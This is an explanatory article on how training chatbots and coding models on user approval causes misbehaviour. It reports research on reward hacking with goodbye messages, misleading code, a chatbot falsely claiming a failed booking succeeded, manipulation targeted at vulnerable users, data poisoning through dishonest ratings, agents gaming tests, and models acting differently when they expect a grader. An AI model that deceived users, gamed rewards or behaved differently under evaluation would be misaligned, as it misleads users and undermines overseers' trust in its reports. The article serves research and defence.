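Meta has published a clearer measurement with real users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

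| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hearts received | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish. Few replies contained "bye", though, so most of the extra hearts probably came from something else. Han and colleagues found that the chatbot had also become more cheerful.

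The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also tended to give refusals low scores, even appropriate ones, because users rarely put a heart on them. A model that predicts developers' approval could likewise give a low score to a warning that the requested code is unsafe.

Meta's main remedy was to limit the weight on hearts. With a weight of 0.1, the chatbot didn't repeat itself in the same way, but it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as before. A smaller weight reduces the influence of a biased signal without removing the bias. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model, so it could have missed some of the damage.

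### Can training make bugs harder to spot?

The most direct evidence that learning from users' approval can go wrong comes from an experiment with serious flaws. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small code model on difficult programming puzzles. In a pilot study, they had found that people checked programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so they gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle, and 0 otherwise.

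Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share that were correct barely changed. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it.

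The students put in no less effort on the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to depend on their tests. Some of these programs passed every test a student wrote.

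In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found problems in the experiment's code. Their strongest evidence concerns a companion experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Under those conditions, training could make the model's arguments more persuasive but could hardly make its answers more accurate.

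The critics gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The software truncated roughly 30% to 35% of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit could have favoured dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. The critics didn't rerun this experiment or any of the human evaluations, so it isn't known how much of the effect on code would remain.

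Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They stand by their conclusion. They said that popular training software often truncates text, and that they had withheld the stories to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The 47.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a company trains a coding assistant today. But the critics don't dispute that training on people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead them. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, as distinct from feedback from paid evaluators like those Wen and colleagues studied.

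### Lying about a failed booking

Carroll had earlier co-led the study *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the users couldn't see the error. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

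A coding agent could do much the same by reporting "all tests pass" after the test command crashed. A developer who doesn't open the log might give that answer a thumbs-up.

A model can learn to behave badly even when only a small minority of users reward it for doing so. In conversations resembling therapy, 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

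Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This hardly reduced the harmful advice, although it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety benchmarks. They then had another model remove problematic conversations before each round of training. The booking chatbot stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

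The researchers had designed the simulated users to be easy to exploit, and real people may be harder to exploit. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic. Results from simulated feedback may therefore exaggerate how quickly a model learns to manipulate people.

### A few users can plant false content

A user can also give dishonest ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that through such ratings, one ordinary user with no access to the training system could change how a model answered everyone. They planted facts about an imaginary animal, false financial news, and a preference for code that skips a standard security check. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine evaluation could easily have missed the change.

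Insecure code was easier to plant than false facts. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them malicious, the model wrote the insecure pattern in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding prompts. The invented animal rarely appeared in open-ended answers, and even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. Models have already seen plenty of insecure code, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to overwrite what it has learned.

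Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before the attack. The experiments all used small open models, and commercial systems may have protections that the researchers couldn't test.

One defence is to limit how much each account can influence training. If a company counted at most five ratings from each account on a topic, an attacker would need 20 accounts to have 100 malicious ratings counted. Someone prepared to open 20 accounts could still do this, and the limit would also discard honest reports from the most diligent users.

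This kind of limit can't correct mistakes that most users share. If developers in general accept 60% of wrong suggestions, weighting every developer equally still gives a wrong suggestion a reward of 0.35.

### Waiting to see whether the code lasts

To correct those shared mistakes, the company needs evidence from after the moment of acceptance. One option is persistence. Suppose the company waits a while and counts accepted code as rejected if the developer has removed it by then. Let k be the share of the wrong accepted code that developers remove in time. A wrong suggestion then earns

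0.35 − 0.6 × k

because each removal turns a reward of 0.75 into −0.25, a loss of 1. Showing the wrong suggestion stops paying only when k is above 58%. Developers might well remove that much of the code that crashes at once, but not of the code with the date bug.

Rewarding persistence can also penalize good code, because developers sometimes delete it when a design changes. In an early study of Copilot's users, Ziegler and colleagues found that the acceptance rate matched developers' perceived productivity better than how long the accepted code survived. A company that wants satisfied customers therefore has some reason to keep rewarding acceptance.

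Later reverts and incidents are stronger evidence because somebody has found a real problem, but they are rare. If the company could trace only 10% of the wrong accepted code to a later incident, each incident would need a penalty of about 5.8, nearly eight times the reward for an acceptance, to remove the incentive to make wrong suggestions. A penalty that large would do real damage if it were applied to code that didn't cause the incident. If thousands of insurance quotes turn out to use the wrong age, the cause could be the AI's date function, a later edit by a colleague or the spreadsheet itself.

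Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated what would happen after a conversation instead of waiting to find out. Their chatbots advised shoppers choosing between three products. As a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, its ratings rose but the shoppers' purchases served them worse and worse. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, although neither did.

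The researchers then had another model simulate the purchase and its outcome before the rating. The chatbot trained on these later ratings correctly reported that no product had an 8K screen, and purchase quality and satisfaction both rose. Most of the ratings came from a language model, but the new method also did better in a study with human participants.

For code, the simulation would have to include the input that exposes the fault. If a model simulated a year of customer imports but every customer was born in the 1980s, the faulty date function would still get a good rating.

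### Tests as the reward

Tests can catch a wrong program that looks right to a person. Wen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for passing all of a puzzle's tests, 34 on average, instead of only the two easiest. That model became more accurate, and its wrong programs misled people far less often. This suggests that the narrow reward caused much of the problem.

But a model can also exploit tests. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent first deletes a feature from a working program. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and its reward depends on whether the feature's tests pass. Cursor reports that creating such tasks at scale led to unexpected reward hacking. A simple hack would be to mark a failing test as "skip".

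Even if the agent used no tricks, a reward based on its own tests would reinforce the faulty date function. It would do so more consistently than human approval does, because a developer might occasionally have noticed the two-digit year.

### Experts and held-out evaluations

Experts can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but this helps only if their objections can stop a release. Experts also see few conversations. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users' conversations has about a 13% chance of including no affected users. Testers who only chat with the model themselves could miss the behaviour completely, because the model would respond to them as experts.

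Researchers have built models for practising such audits. In 2025, four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their auditing techniques. A real audit is harder in one respect, because nobody can tell the auditors whether there is anything to find.

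A held-out evaluation, a set of tests that the company never uses for training, can catch a problem that the reward missed only if it measures that problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training. GitHub's final A/B test of its edit suggestions measures how often developers accept or hide them and how quickly they appear, so it would favour a model that makes convincing errors over one that makes fewer errors.

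A model may also behave differently when it expects a grade. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that reinforcement learning had made a model more sensitive to what it believed a grader wanted, according to the Chinese news article *你的AI在干活还是在刷分* (钟, 2026). OpenAI trained two copies of the model on documents about a grader's taste in coding style, such as whether to write an ordinary loop or a more compact form. One copy learned that the grader liked a style, and the other learned that the grader disliked it. The two copies' code differed more when the researchers made this comparison later in training. When the documents instead contrasted the wishes of users and developers, the difference stayed near zero.

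In another test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then faced a task that required that tool. Whether later versions kept the promise depended heavily on what they believed the grader would reward. A high score for honesty could therefore mean only that the model had recognised an honesty test. These versions had not yet received safety training, so the finding may not apply to released products.

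Released models do seem to be improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model can make mistakes without cheating, and a reward based on acceptance would still reinforce any mistake that developers failed to notice.
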